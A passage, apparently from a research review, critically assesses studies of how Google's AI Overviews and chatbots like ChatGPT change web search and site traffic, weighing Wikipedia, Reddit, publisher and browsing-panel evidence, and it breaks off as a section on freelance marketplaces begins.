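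PPC Land reports that Google dismissed Pew's findings, saying the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Pew's panel was recruited to represent American adults, so it is a better guide to the population than Prolific's volunteers. A more specific weakness is that Pew collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the searches had taken place, and some pages will have gained or lost a summary in between. If the resulting errors were random, they made the measured gap too small.

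### Publishers' referral counts

Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers, has recorded much larger losses than the experiment would predict. As reported in AllMind's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted*, its data show these changes between 2024 and 2025:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Google Search referrals, all publishers | −34% |
| Google Search referrals, small publishers | −60% |
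| Google Search referrals, medium publishers | −47% |
| Google Search referrals, large publishers | −22% |
| Referrals from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles | −15% |
| Total publisher traffic | −6% |

Total traffic fell far less than search referrals because readers also arrive in other ways. If those other sources held steady, search supplied about 18% of the traffic (6 ÷ 34). Chatbots replaced few of the lost visits, supplying less than 1% of page views even after ChatGPT referrals had more than tripled.

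AI Overviews probably account for less than half of the 34% fall. At the 18% prevalence Pew measured in March 2025, the experiment's click rates imply a fall of 6%. Even if summaries had removed every click from the searches that showed them, the fall would have been 17%. Summaries became more common later in 2025, but at 42% of searches the expected fall is 15%. The rest needs another explanation, such as changes in how Google ranks sites, fewer searches for news after the 2024 American election, or readers moving to chatbots. Summaries could explain more of the loss if they divert far more clicks from publishers than from other websites, but Scrunch's findings suggest they mostly appear where publishers had few clicks to lose.

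The size of the loss depends heavily on whose traffic is measured. Graphite's *Top SEO Myths Debunked With Real Data on Ahrefs Podcast* reports that search traffic to 40,000 large American sites fell only about 2.5% over 2024 and 2025. Columbia Journalism Review's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025) reports that worldwide search traffic fell 15% in the year to July 2025. Both figures come from Similarweb. Graphite advises companies on search traffic and so has an interest in showing a smaller decline, but its figure is compatible with Chartbeat's because most large websites are not news publishers.

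Referral counts are the product of searches and clicks per search, and a publisher can't see either number for the web as a whole. IAB Europe, a trade association for digital advertising, warns of a similar limit in its own data from hundreds of European sites. It says publishers cannot determine the full extent of substitution from their records because some kinds of search may also be growing.

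### Google's claims about volume and quality

Google maintains that the number of organic clicks it sends to websites has been stable. That can be true even if summaries reduce clicks per search, provided that people search enough more. Zyppy's *How AI Overviews Shift Traffic From Publishers to Google* cites a Similarweb estimate, as of 2025, that American visits to Google had risen by 9% since the summaries launched. If searches rose as much as visits did, total clicks would change as follows:

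summaries on 18% of searches: 1.09 × 0.94 = 1.02, a rise of 2%

summaries on 42% of searches: 1.09 × 0.85 = 0.93, a fall of 7%

Google's claim was therefore arithmetically possible in 2025, but for it to hold in 2026, searches would have to grow roughly twice as much. Even steady total clicks would not show that summaries did no harm, because people might have searched 9% more even without the summaries, and websites would then have missed out on the extra clicks.

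The other part of Google's defence is that the remaining clicks are worth more. Liz Reid, who runs Google's search products, has described them as "higher-quality clicks" that show a stronger intention to buy and lead to longer visits. If summaries mostly removed pointless visits, the average quality of the remaining visits should rise. As a hypothetical example, if 30 of every 61 clicks ended in a quick exit and summaries removed 23 of those 30, the share of quick exits would drop from 49% to 18%.

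Agarwal and Sen found no such improvement in quality. According to PPC Land, people in the two groups were about equally likely to go back to the results or to leave within ten seconds, and they spent similar amounts of time on the page. This is good evidence against a large improvement, but it does not rule out a modest one, particularly because time on a page is hard to measure and the reported measures do not include purchases.

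### More visits at lower click rates

*Does AI Displace or Complement Web Traffic?* (Duch-Brown, Peukert and colleagues) proposes a model in which AI summaries can bring a website more visits even though people click less often. Someone who sees only a link must open the page to learn much from it, whereas a summary gives useful information before the click. The model predicts that summaries lower both the click rate and the number of pages viewed per visit. But summaries may also expose a site to more people, for example by citing it on searches where few would have scrolled down to its link.

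Suppose Google shows a site to 1,000 searchers a week, 5% of them click, and each visitor views two pages. The site gets 50 visits and 100 page views. If summaries double its exposure while the click rate falls to 3% and visitors view 1.8 pages each, the site gets 60 visits and 108 page views. A researcher who looked only at the click rate would report a loss of 40%. After that fall, exposure has to grow by two thirds to keep visits at 50.

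The experiment suggests that this did not happen for the web as a whole, because total clicks on affected searches fell even when clicks on cited sources were counted. Individual sites could still gain at the expense of others. For instance, Zhang and colleagues found more activity in the Reddit communities that summaries can cite, while Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found fewer visits to Wikipedia.

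Duch-Brown and colleagues plan to test the model on weekly traffic to many websites, using Google's staged rollout of its AI features. Their abstract reports no estimates. Such a test could capture the slower growth in exposure that a two-week experiment misses, but it would have to assume parallel trends, whereas Agarwal and Sen could rely on random assignment.

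## How the choice of comparison group changes the answer for AI Overviews

Google gave AI Overviews to all American users on 14 May 2024 and extended them to six more countries, including the United Kingdom, India and Japan, on 15 August. Two studies have used this rollout to follow one website each for months. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that Wikipedia lost traffic, while Zhang and colleagues found that Reddit gained comments. Both studies used difference-in-differences, and their results depend heavily on the comparison group.

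### Two versions of one Wikipedia study

Wikipedia has separate editions in many languages. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compare English articles, which have many American readers, with the same articles in languages whose readers mostly did not have AI Overviews yet. In February 2026 they reported that English articles had lost about 15% of their page views. By August they had rebuilt the study, and the new version reports falls of 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. Almost everything had changed:

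| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | All page views, daily | Visits from search engines, monthly |
| Comparison editions | Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, pooled | German and French, separately |
| Effect starts | 22 March 2024, when Google began a US test | May 2024, the US launch |
| Data end | 14 August 2024 | December 2024 |
| Articles | 52,262 that had been on a most-read list | A separate sample for each pair of languages |
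| Model | Linear regression on levels | Poisson |
| Estimated fall | 15% | 5.45% and 4.82% |

It is tempting to credit the smaller estimates to better comparison languages. But the February version also included some reruns that changed one thing at a time, and they show that the model alone could have made as much difference. The percentages for the first, fourth and fifth rows are relative to English articles' average views before the test:

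| Change to the February analysis | Estimated fall |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Poisson model | 3.5% |
| Logs, weighted by earlier traffic | 8.1% |
| Test period left out, effect starts in mid-May | 17% |
| Only articles on the most-read lists of both English and another language | 20% |

The choice of model matters so much because English articles had about 1,458 views a day before the test and the others about 144. If every edition had lost 10% of its views, the English articles would have lost 146 a day and the others 14. In a regression in levels, the difference of 132 views would have appeared as a 9% loss caused by AI Overviews.

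The 20% estimate has a different problem: its sample was chosen from the articles that were most read before the test, and many such articles are popular only briefly, because of a death, a film or an election. Their views would have fallen anyway, and the fall in the absolute number of views is largest in English. The main February sample, built from similar lists, probably has the same problem to a lesser degree.

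The February data also show a possible earlier trend. Before the test, English articles were losing about 0.5 views a day relative to the others, with a p-value of 0.068. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan call this small, but over the 146 days between the midpoints of the periods before and after the test began, a steady drift at that rate would account for 73 of the 221 views lost, or a third of the effect.

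The reruns do not test the change in outcome from page views to search referrals. Page views, unlike search referrals, include clicks from one Wikipedia article to another and visits from bookmarks. Neither version reports page views relative to German and French, or search referrals relative to the original four languages together, so we can't say how much of the drop from 15% to about 5% comes from the change in outcome, languages, dates or sample.

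### The same English decline with three comparison editions

The rebuilt version shows fairly directly how the choice of comparison language affects the result, because it repeats the analysis with Japanese, using the same outcome and model. This comparison has to stop in July 2024 because Japan got AI Overviews in August.

| Comparison edition | Months after launch | Change in English search visits | Change in comparison edition | Estimated effect |
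|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | May to December | −15% to −16% | −11% | −5.45% |
| French | May to December | −15% to −16% | −12% | −4.82% |
| Japanese | May to July | −15% to −16% | +1.5% | −16.53% |

English search traffic fell by about the same percentage in all three samples. The estimate triples when Japanese is the comparison group because Japanese traffic rose slightly while German and French traffic fell. Some of that difference between the comparison groups may come from the different months sampled rather than the language.

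School holidays are one possible reason. American and European schools close for much of the summer, whereas Japanese schools are in session for most of May to July. If students look up less during the holidays, English traffic would fall relative to Japanese traffic every summer, with or without AI. Running the same comparison for 2023 would show whether this happens, but the paper doesn't include this placebo test.

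The usual tests for earlier trends did not reveal the problem. In the five months before May, English search traffic drifted relative to Japanese by only 0.2% a month, which is not significant. The fall was still 14% to 15% after allowing for that drift to continue. A seasonal difference that begins in May would not appear in data from December to April.

German and French look like better comparisons, because their readers have similar holidays and their traffic moved more like English traffic. But an English decline relative to them could still have other causes. For example, if English speakers moved from Google to chatbots faster than German speakers did, English search referrals would have fallen further than German ones even without AI Overviews. A study reported by King's College London found that Wikipedia use grew more slowly in languages where ChatGPT was available than in those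 where it was not, but did not fall outright. The effect of chatbots therefore seems modest, but the effect that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan are trying to measure is also small, at about 5%.

### Partial exposure

Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and until mid-August 2024 few other readers had AI Overviews. The estimates therefore average the effect on exposed readers with no effect on everyone else. If the exposed share is 40%, the German estimate implies that American search traffic fell by 5.45 ÷ 0.40 = 13.6%. A further step gives a check on each estimate. In Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment, a summary removed 38% of the clicks on the searches where it appeared. Dividing by that figure gives the share of Americans' Wikipedia searches that must have shown a summary:

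| Comparison edition | Fall in all English search traffic | Implied fall in American traffic | Searches that must have shown a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 4.8% | 12% | 32% |
| German | 5.5% | 14% | 36% |
| Japanese | 16.5% | 41% | 109% |

The Japanese estimate is impossible under these assumptions. Summaries may take more clicks from Wikipedia than from the average site, but even if they took half the clicks Wikipedia would otherwise get when they appear, 83% of searches would have had to show a summary. Pew found summaries on only 18% of all searches in March 2025. The February estimate has the same problem, because a 15% fall in total page views implies that Americans viewed 38% fewer pages, including pages they did not reach through a search engine.

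For German and French, the table probably overstates the effect on exposed readers, because readers in Britain and India also had AI Overviews for the last four and a half months of the data. If the exposed share averaged 60%, the German estimate would imply a 9% fall among exposed readers and summaries on 24% of their searches. That is more believable for an encyclopedia, because summaries often appear for questions. UCLA Anderson Review reports summaries on 57.9% of question searches, though this figure probably describes a time when summaries were more common than in 2024.

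Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan called their February estimates lower bounds because of this dilution. That is correct if the comparison is sound, but dividing by the exposed share magnifies any bias along with the effect. If English traffic would have fallen 3% further than German traffic even without AI Overviews, the true effect would be 1 − 0.9455 ÷ 0.97 = 2.5% of all English search traffic, and 6% of American traffic instead of 14%.

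SISTRIX's *AI Overviews in Germany*, a later analysis by a search-software company, estimates that the summaries reduced Wikipedia's traffic from Google in Germany by 5.56%. This is close to the English figure of 5.45%, but it is weak confirmation because the two figures cover different groups of readers. Google had launched the summaries in Germany, while the English figure includes readers who did not have them, which lowers the estimate.

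The revision also lowers any estimate of publishers' losses from AI Overviews that is based on the study. The February version put the annual loss at 4.2 billion page views, which would be worth $36 million to $102 million to a site that sold advertising. The later method puts it at 1.2 billion visits, worth $11 million to $37 million.

### Reddit communities that summaries can cite

Zhang and colleagues used Reddit's adult communities as a comparison group for its general ones. Both can appear in Google's ordinary search results, but Google's content policy bars AI Overviews from citing the adult communities. The researchers tracked 70,683 general and 34,329 adult communities daily from January 2024 to July 2025. They treated 15 August 2024, when AI Overviews rolled out internationally, as the start of the effect.

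After that date, general communities gained 12.6 comments a day relative to adult ones, or 12.0% of their earlier average. The number of people commenting each day rose by 12.4%, so the growth came mainly from additional commenters. In percentage terms, small and mid-sized communities gained most. When communities are ranked by number of members, comments rose by 56% in the second-smallest quarter and by 10% in the largest. The researchers conclude that summaries lead readers to communities they would not have found otherwise.

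The averages behind these estimates show where the gains come from:

| Daily average per community | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, general | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| Comments, adult | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |
| Commenters, general | 53.6 | 60.0 | +6.4 |
| Commenters, adult | 12.95 | 12.66 | −0.3 |

More than a quarter of the estimated gain in comments comes from a fall of 11% in the adult communities. The result for commenters depends less on the comparison group, since only about 4% of it comes from the adult communities. The study measures effects in levels, so the gap in baseline size matters here too, but in the other direction. A proportional comparison would give a rise of 22% in comments (1.087 ÷ 0.893) and 14% in commenters.

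### Whether adult communities are a fair comparison

Adult and general communities on Reddit share a website and its technical changes, which is an advantage over comparing Reddit with another site, but they have little else in common. Many adult communities exist to share pictures, and earlier research cited in the study found that about 98% of the people active in adult communities did not appear in general ones. This limits spillovers through shared members, but it also gives less reason to expect both groups to follow the same trend. For example, a US presidential election fell within the period after the launch and would have prompted far more discussion in general communities. The large percentage gains in small communities count somewhat against the election as an explanation, since most political discussion takes place in large ones.

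Zhang and colleagues deal more convincingly with age-verification laws, which might have driven people away from adult content. The American state laws apply to sites where about a third or more of the material is sexual, but by one estimate only 5% of Reddit's posts are adult. Reddit began checking ages in Britain only in the last week of the main data.

A more serious problem is that summaries can affect adult communities without citing them. To check Google's policy, the researchers typed the titles of 500 posts from adult communities into Google in April 2026. Of these, 190 produced a summary, and none of the summaries cited adult content, as the policy requires. Someone who searched for one of those subjects could have read the summary and never reached the adult post. If so, AI Overviews reduced activity in the comparison group and made the gain in general communities look too large.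 Even if this explains the whole decline in adult comments, general communities still gained 9.2 comments a day, or 8.7%. But without another comparison group, we can't tell how much of that gain would have happened without AI Overviews.

The study therefore estimates how much better a community does if summaries can cite it, once summaries exist. This differs from the effect of introducing summaries. Suppose that AI Overviews cut search visits by 10% in general communities and by 25% in adult ones. The comparison would show an advantage for general communities, although both had lost visitors. Reddit's overall growth could hide both losses.

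### The licensing deal and the start date

On 22 February 2024, Google signed a deal to license Reddit's content, and on 5 March it made a change to its ranking system that sent Reddit much more search traffic. If either change continued to help general communities more than adult ones, the gain would be counted as an effect of AI Overviews. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by treating each date as a placebo launch and comparing the 30 days before it with the 30 days after. The estimate for the licensing deal is −0.14 comments a day, with a 95% range of about −2.1 to +1.9.

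This rules out a large immediate jump in comments, but not a gradual increase. Google might have taken months to use the licensed material or to give Reddit more prominence, and a 30-day window would miss that. The windows also overlap, so the 30 days after the licensing deal include the ranking change.

If the effect is real, the August start date should make the estimate too small rather than too large, because Americans already had AI Overviews for three months of the "before" period. Moving the start to 14 May gives gains of 10.1% in comments and 10.5% in commenters, slightly smaller than with the August date. The researchers attribute the difference to the extra effect of the international rollout. That is plausible, but a gradual rise from another cause could also explain it.

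Monthly estimates raise some doubt about parallel trends. Compared with July 2024, general communities' lead in commenters was significantly smaller in every month from March to June, and two of those months came before the American launch. The findings are also fragile by a sensitivity test that Zhang and colleagues report. A departure from parallel trends greater than 30% of the largest one before the launch would make the result for comments insignificant, and the threshold for commenters is 50%.

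### Experience-based and factual communities

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by content type. They expected summaries to replace factual content (a replacement effect) but to lead readers to experience-based content, such as discussions of what it is like to live in a city (a discovery effect).

They had an AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, classify each community from its name, title and description. The model applied one rule, which was whether a user could get most of the value by reading the posts alone, with no comments or interaction. It classed 59,450 communities as factual and 45,525 as experience-based. Relative to adult communities of the same kind, general communities gained the following:

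| | Factual | Experience-based | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per day | +7.7 | +17.6 | 2.3 |
| Commenters per day | +3.5 | +9.9 | 2.8 |

These ratios fit the theory, but they could be large for other reasons. They compare numbers of comments, so if experience-based communities started out busier, the ratios would be large even if both groups grew by the same percentage. A more fundamental problem is that the rule uses the importance of comments to define experience-based communities, and the outcome is also measured in comments. Even if summaries had sent the same number of extra visitors to both kinds of community, we would expect more extra comments where people come to talk. The factual group is also an odd mixture, since the instructions put memes and image galleries there alongside news and sports scores.

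In addition, the factual communities gained comments. A replacement effect may exist within Reddit, but if so the discovery effect outweighed it.

Most of the experience-based communities' advantage disappeared after Google launched AI Mode worldwide on 21 August 2025. Their extra gain over factual communities fell from 9.5 to −0.2 comments a day, and from 6.3 to 2.6 commenters. The researchers attribute this to people being able to ask follow-up questions in AI Mode, which gives them less need to visit the discussion. This is consistent with Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which people assigned to AI Mode clicked less.

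The timing gives this explanation some support. The overall gain in comments held steady from April to July 2025, then declined after the worldwide launch and was indistinguishable from zero by November. But some Americans had been able to use AI Mode since May, without any visible decline. A temporary boost to general communities would also have faded, whatever its cause. Britain's new age checks are a poor explanation for the decline, because they would have reduced activity in adult communities and so made general communities look better by comparison.

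### Substitute for Wikipedia, complement to Reddit

Both studies may be broadly right if AI Overviews substitute for Wikipedia by giving readers the fact they wanted, and complement Reddit by pointing them to a conversation. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that AI Overviews cite Wikipedia heavily too, so citation alone cannot explain the opposite effects, and the difference would have to come from the sites' content.

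Comparing topics within Wikipedia offers limited help here. In the February version, culture articles lost 19.6% of their views, geography 16.6%, history and society 9.9%, and science and technology 7.4%. Perhaps a short summary satisfies someone curious about an actor but not someone studying chemistry. But culture articles also have more short-lived surges of interest, which would produce the same ranking in a study of recently popular articles.

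The other explanation is that the signs differ because the studies compare different groups and measure different outcomes. The Wikipedia study counts visits, and compares readers who mostly had no summaries with a mix of readers who did and did not. The Reddit study counts comments, and compares communities that summaries can cite with communities they cannot. Few visitors write comments, so Reddit could have lost readers while gaining commenters. AI Overviews may therefore have reduced visits to both sites, which would be consistent with both results.

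The fall in visits to Wikipedia is more credible than the gain for Reddit, partly because summaries reduced clicks in general in the randomised experiment. The size of the fall is uncertain, but 5% is a much better guide than 15%. Being citable probably helped Reddit, at least for a while. It is much less clear that Reddit gained from the introduction of AI Overviews, or that the type of content decides which sites gain.

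The easiest further test would be to rerun both comparisons for the same months of 2023, before Google launched AI Overviews. If English traffic also fell relative to German traffic that year, or general communities gained relative to adult ones, the estimates should shrink accordingly.

Applying one design to both Wikipedia and Reddit would be more informative. From mid-May to mid-August 2024, Americans had AI Overviews while Canadians and Australians did not, and all could read the same English articles and Reddit threads. If American visits to Wikipedia fell and those to Reddit rose, relative to Canadian and Australian visits, the explanation based on content would be much stronger. If visits to both sites fell, the current studies probably find opposite effects because their designs differ.

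Randomly hiding the summaries and counting visits to each site would remove the need to assume parallel trends. Agarwal and Sen's extension already recorded where people clicked, but the group that saw summaries made only about 6,000 clicks on searches that triggered them. If 3% of those clicks went to Reddit, that would be only about 180 visits, so a clear answer would probably require a much larger experiment.

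## What people do after they adopt a chatbot

Browsing panels can show where a website's missing visitors went, which the site's own records cannot, because panels follow the same people across many sites before and after they start using a chatbot. Two research groups have used the American panel of Comscore, a company that measures web traffic, and their findings seem to conflict. Padilla and colleagues found that people who adopt a chatbot eventually search the web about a fifth less. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Search* that adopters search more for a while and visit a wider range of websites.

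### Why people adopt when they do

People often take up a chatbot when they have a new project, such as a course, that would have made them search more anyway. Suppose a student normally makes 40 searches a week and a new course doubles that. She takes up a chatbot in the first week of the course, and from then on it replaces a quarter of her searches:

| | Searches without the chatbot | Actual searches | Change since before adoption | True effect |
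|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week before adoption | 40 | 40 | | |
| During the course | 80 | 60 | +50% | −25% |
| After the course | 40 | 30 | −25% | −25% |

During the course, she uses both tools more, so they look like complements even though the chatbot is a substitute throughout. The comparison can also overstate substitution. If she adopts the chatbot a few weeks into the course, she makes 80 searches in the week before adoption, and after the course she seems to have cut her searching by 63%.

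Adopters also search more than other people before they adopt. Padilla and colleagues' adopters had been making 33 searches a week, compared with 8 for the panel as a whole. Those adopters had used a chatbot for at least three consecutive weeks. When the requirement was two weeks, the earlier rate was 27 searches a week, and when it was five, the rate was 44. The most regular chatbot users were already the heaviest searchers, so comparing users with non-users would raise the same problem as it did for Gentzkow's newspaper readers.

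### A rise in searches, then a fall

Padilla and colleagues therefore compare earlier adopters with later ones. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, the November 2026 version of the study by Shi and colleagues, repeats the exercise for ChatGPT alone, with 1,008 adopters from late 2024 to mid-2025. Both found that searches rose at adoption and fell later:

| Change in weekly searches | First 3 or 4 weeks | Up to week 19 | From week 20 |
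|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla and colleagues | +56% | −1% (not significant) | −22% |
| Shi and colleagues | +25% | −16% | −39% |

The initial rise is probably selection. Padilla and colleagues attribute it partly to their definition of adoption, which requires people to use a chatbot three weeks in a row and therefore to be at their computers. The rise is just as large when they control for visits to email, shopping and news sites, but these controls measure how active people are online, not whether they have a new project.

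The later 22% fall in searching is imprecise, with a 95% range from less than 1% to 43%. Padilla and colleagues argue that selection is an unlikely cause, because it would have to leave searching unchanged for about five months and then reduce it. The academic year could produce roughly that pattern, since someone who adopts a chatbot in January for a spring course reaches week 20 around the start of the summer holidays. The comparison group has the same summer, so this would bias the estimate only if earlier adopters included more students.

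The data show some sign of this. Visits to learning management systems, where students collect and hand in coursework, fell by 37%, although that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. A chatbot can speed up coursework, but students still have to submit it through these systems. Padilla and colleagues' placebo test does not rule this explanation out, because it shuffled adoption dates among users, which would break any link between being a student and adopting early. Dropping the earliest adopters did not change their results significantly, which counts somewhat against the explanation. The later decline that Shi and colleagues found also came mostly in spring and summer, so it does not settle the matter.

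Some of Padilla and colleagues' other long-run estimates are hard to believe. The researchers estimate that visits to online learning platforms fell by 124 page requests a week from an average of 56, which is possible only if adopters would otherwise have more than doubled their use. They also estimate that traffic to email, shopping and news sites fell by 778 requests from an average of 649. They treat this second estimate as no effect because it is not statistically significant, but it is too noisy to show that these sites were unaffected.

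The researchers also estimate that searches phrased as questions fell by 33% and that navigational searches, in which someone types only a website's name, fell by 30%. Only the first fall is statistically significant, probably because navigational searches were rare, at less than one a week. They report a fall only in question searches, which would fit substitution well because most chatbots in 2023 could not link to websites. But if both kinds really fell by similar amounts, some of the decline may reflect people using their computers less rather than replacing searches with chatbots.

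### Which websites lost visits

Padilla and colleagues found that, from week 20, page requests fell by 44% at websites outside the 1,000 most visited, with no significant change at the largest sites. Fewer searches are a plausible cause, since people reach small sites mainly through search engines and often go to large ones directly.

The results for three individual sites are much weaker. The table includes only people who used each site at least ten times during the study:

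| Site | Users | Estimated change in page requests | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 287 | −69% | Below −100% to +3% |
| Wikipedia | 1,634 | −8% | −88% to +72% |
| Reddit | 1,488 | +89% | −77% to +254% |

Padilla and colleagues conclude that Stack Overflow lost visits while Wikipedia and Reddit did not. The Stack Overflow result agrees in direction with the studies of its question counts. But the Wikipedia and Reddit estimates do not rule out a loss of three quarters of those sites' traffic, so they are not evidence that chatbots had no effect on it.

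### Twelve weeks or forty-seven

Gholami and colleagues borrowed Padilla and colleagues' definition of adoption but changed most other parts of the design:

| | Padilla and colleagues | Gholami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 2,041 | 4,394 |
| Adoption dates | December 2022 to December 2023 | August 2023 to January 2024 |
| Follow-up | Up to 47 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Estimator | Built for staggered adoption | Ordinary regression with user and week effects |
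| Activity controls | Email, shopping and news | Email |
| Measure of browsing | Pages requested | Distinct websites visited |

The length of follow-up is enough to explain why the two studies differ on searches. Gholami and colleagues found a rise at adoption that faded over the following weeks, with very noisy estimates from week 8. Padilla and colleagues found much the same over that period, and the decline they found began only around week 20, too late for a 12-week study to detect.

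The estimator and the controls probably matter less. Padilla and colleagues got broadly similar results with the ordinary regression. When they controlled for email alone, the long-run fall was 7.6 searches a week instead of 7.1. The period may matter somewhat, because chatbots improved during 2023, but better chatbots should have replaced more searches, not fewer.

The findings on browsing are compatible because people can visit more websites while viewing fewer pages. For example, someone who used to open ten pages on each of 20 websites and now opens eight pages on each of 24 views 192 pages instead of 200. A chatbot could cause this change by suggesting new sources, but so could a new project, such as planning a move or comparing universities, that takes people to sites they hadn't needed before.

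Gholami and colleagues acknowledge this second explanation and say their estimates describe what happens around adoption rather than isolate a cause. They also found that people made about 6.6 more searches and visited 2.4 more websites in weeks when they visited a chatbot once than in weeks when they did not visit one. Comparing each person with themselves removes lasting differences in taste, but busy weeks still raise both chatbot use and other web use.

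The same problem affects the paper's records of single browsing sessions, which came from 308 volunteers in 2025. Sessions with both a chatbot and a search engine included 20.8 websites on average, compared with 17.1 for sessions with search alone, but people probably use both tools when a task is hard. The paper still concludes that chatbots are best understood as complements to search, which is a stronger claim than its own caveats support.

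### Semrush's claim that ChatGPT expands search

Semrush's *ChatGPT Is Not Replacing Google* (2025) makes the stronger claim that ChatGPT is "expanding" search. The company counted desktop Google sessions among Americans who first used ChatGPT in early 2025, for 90 days before and after that first use. It reports a slight average rise that was not statistically significant.

Semrush's "expansion hypothesis" is that ChatGPT does not reduce use of Google, so any failure to detect a fall counts as support. If ChatGPT adopters' Google use would have stayed level without ChatGPT, then level Google use plus new ChatGPT use is market expansion. But if they had new projects, their Google use should have risen, and level use would mean that ChatGPT had replaced some of it. Semrush shows that Google use was also steady among people who never used ChatGPT, but they may have had no new projects.

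The study has other weaknesses as a test of substitution. Ninety days is about 13 weeks, too short to detect a decline that starts at week 20. Semrush counted people from their first ChatGPT session, so the average includes some who tried it once and left. It also counted Google sessions instead of searches, so a session with two searches counts the same as one with ten.

Semrush also tracked people who used ChatGPT in January 2024 and found that their Google use stayed steady over about 500 days. But its data begin that month, so they don't show how much this group used Google beforehand, and some of the group may have adopted ChatGPT much earlier. The company publishes no estimates or margins of error. It sells marketing tools for both Google and AI search, and the article advises clients to keep investing in both. Semrush's results are a reasonable sign that new users did not abandon Google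 within three months, but not evidence that ChatGPT makes people use Google more.

### Predicting adoption from earlier browsing

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tried to remove selection from Comscore data by using an instrument, a variable that affects whether people adopt a chatbot but should not otherwise affect their later browsing. Their instrument is the share of a household's browsing in 2021 that went to websites doing things ChatGPT can also do, so a new project in 2023 cannot have influenced it.

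They found that adopting ChatGPT didn't change the total time people spent on productive tasks, counting time on ChatGPT itself, but greatly increased leisure browsing. The categories that lost time were those ChatGPT can replace, such as search and news. If this is right, ChatGPT reduces use of some websites and indirectly increases use of others, because people spend the time they save on entertainment.

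The estimated increase in leisure browsing is about 150 log points, or 4.5 times the original amount, which is implausibly large. The instrument is the likely reason. Households one standard deviation higher on the 2021 measure were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by December 2024. The method essentially divides the difference in browsing by the difference in adoption:

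0.0375 ÷ 0.025 = 1.5, or 150 log points

A difference of about 4% in leisure browsing between more and less exposed households is therefore enough to produce the result, and the method multiplies any error in that difference by 40. The choice of 2021 makes an error likely because many people were studying and job hunting from home during the pandemic, and their home browsing would have shifted towards leisure afterwards even without ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues control for demographics, region and broad browsing habits, but even a small remaining difference would noticeably affect the result.

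### When OpenAI changes who has access

A change in access is better evidence than a decision to adopt, because the company sets the date. Someone who starts a course in February is no more likely than anyone else to get a new feature that week. Researchers can also base the comparison on everyone who gained access, whether or not they used the feature, so the result does not depend on who chose to use it.

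Shi, Zhu and Gu used three such dates in *Answering Without Referring* (July 2026). OpenAI gave ChatGPT Search, which lets ChatGPT look things up on the web, to paying subscribers on 31 October 2024, to free account holders on 16 December, and to people without an account on 5 February 2025. The researchers compared 3,882 households that gained access with households that had not used ChatGPT or its rival Claude. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo fell by 3.1 a week, or 9.4%, and the fall reached 17% after twenty weeks. Several headlines reported the 9% figure, including Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search*.

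Although OpenAI chose the dates, people had already chosen whether to use ChatGPT. If ChatGPT users were already moving away from search engines faster than others, the estimate would include that trend. When the researchers compared account holders with people who used ChatGPT without an account, the fall shrank to 4.9%. That estimate could be too small, because the people without accounts got the same feature seven weeks later.

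The November version of the study relies on the February date alone. It compares 945 households that had used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's Gemini, so both groups had already chosen to use a chatbot. After the change, ChatGPT use rose, but the estimated effect on searches was 0.00 a week, with a 95% range of roughly −3.7 to +3.7. That range includes the July estimate of −3.1, but a second estimator that uses more of the earlier weeks gives a narrower range, about −1.8 to +2.2, that excludes it. The 9.4% figure is therefore no longer a good summary of this research.

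Shi and colleagues did find a fall of 3.7 searches, or 36%, among households that had made no more than 18.5 searches a week. Heavier searchers showed no clear change. One possible reason is that they more often use Google to reach sites such as YouTube, which a chatbot cannot replace. The researchers call their statistical inference exploratory because they chose the estimator and this split after comparing alternatives.

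The drop also seems too large for the rise in ChatGPT use. The lighter searchers had only 0.11 more ChatGPT sessions a week, so each extra session would have to have replaced 34 searches. The data include few conversations by people without accounts, so the true rise in ChatGPT use was probably larger. People may also have replaced searches in conversations they would have had anyway. Even so, the mismatch is a reason to treat the 36% with caution.

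The overall result of zero is consistent with the 22% fall after adoption because it measures what happened when existing ChatGPT users gained one more feature. They had already moved whatever searches the older version could handle. Gemini was improving too, and if it was also drawing its users away from search, the comparison would understate ChatGPT's effect.

### Outages and the Italian ban

Outages and bans take a chatbot away from people who already rely on it. If searches jump while ChatGPT is down, search and ChatGPT are substitutes for those users, at least in the short run. Outages are not perfectly random, though, because heavy demand can cause them. Demand is heaviest when people have a lot of work, which also increases searching. Comparing an outage with the same hours in other weeks accounts for the usual daily pattern but not for an unusually busy day.

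Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just released news. This suggests that ChatGPT complements trading, presumably because it helps investors digest the news. The finding does not show what investors would have used if ChatGPT had never existed. An investor who would find another source if ChatGPT were gone for good may wait if they expect it back in an hour.

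Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that Italian programmers' output fell briefly during the 2023 ChatGPT ban, by around half over the first two working days. The drop reflects both the loss of ChatGPT's help and the time people spent trying to regain access. The number of Google searches would also be a misleading measure, because some of the extra searches during a ban are for ways to evade it.

A two-day ban is also too short for a forum to win back experts it has lost to ChatGPT, so people who return with questions may find nobody to answer them. Forum questions could therefore rise only slightly during a ban even if ChatGPT had drawn many people away in the months before it.

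## Demand, pay and competition in freelance marketplaces

Clients use freelance marketplaces such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com to hire people for short remote jobs, like writing product descriptions or building a website. Researchers looked for signs of displacement on these sites early because a client can stop hiring from one week to the next, while a company may take a year to cut a salaried job. The platforms also record most of the hiring process. A client posts a job with a budget, freelancers bid for it, and the client picks one and pays through the site.

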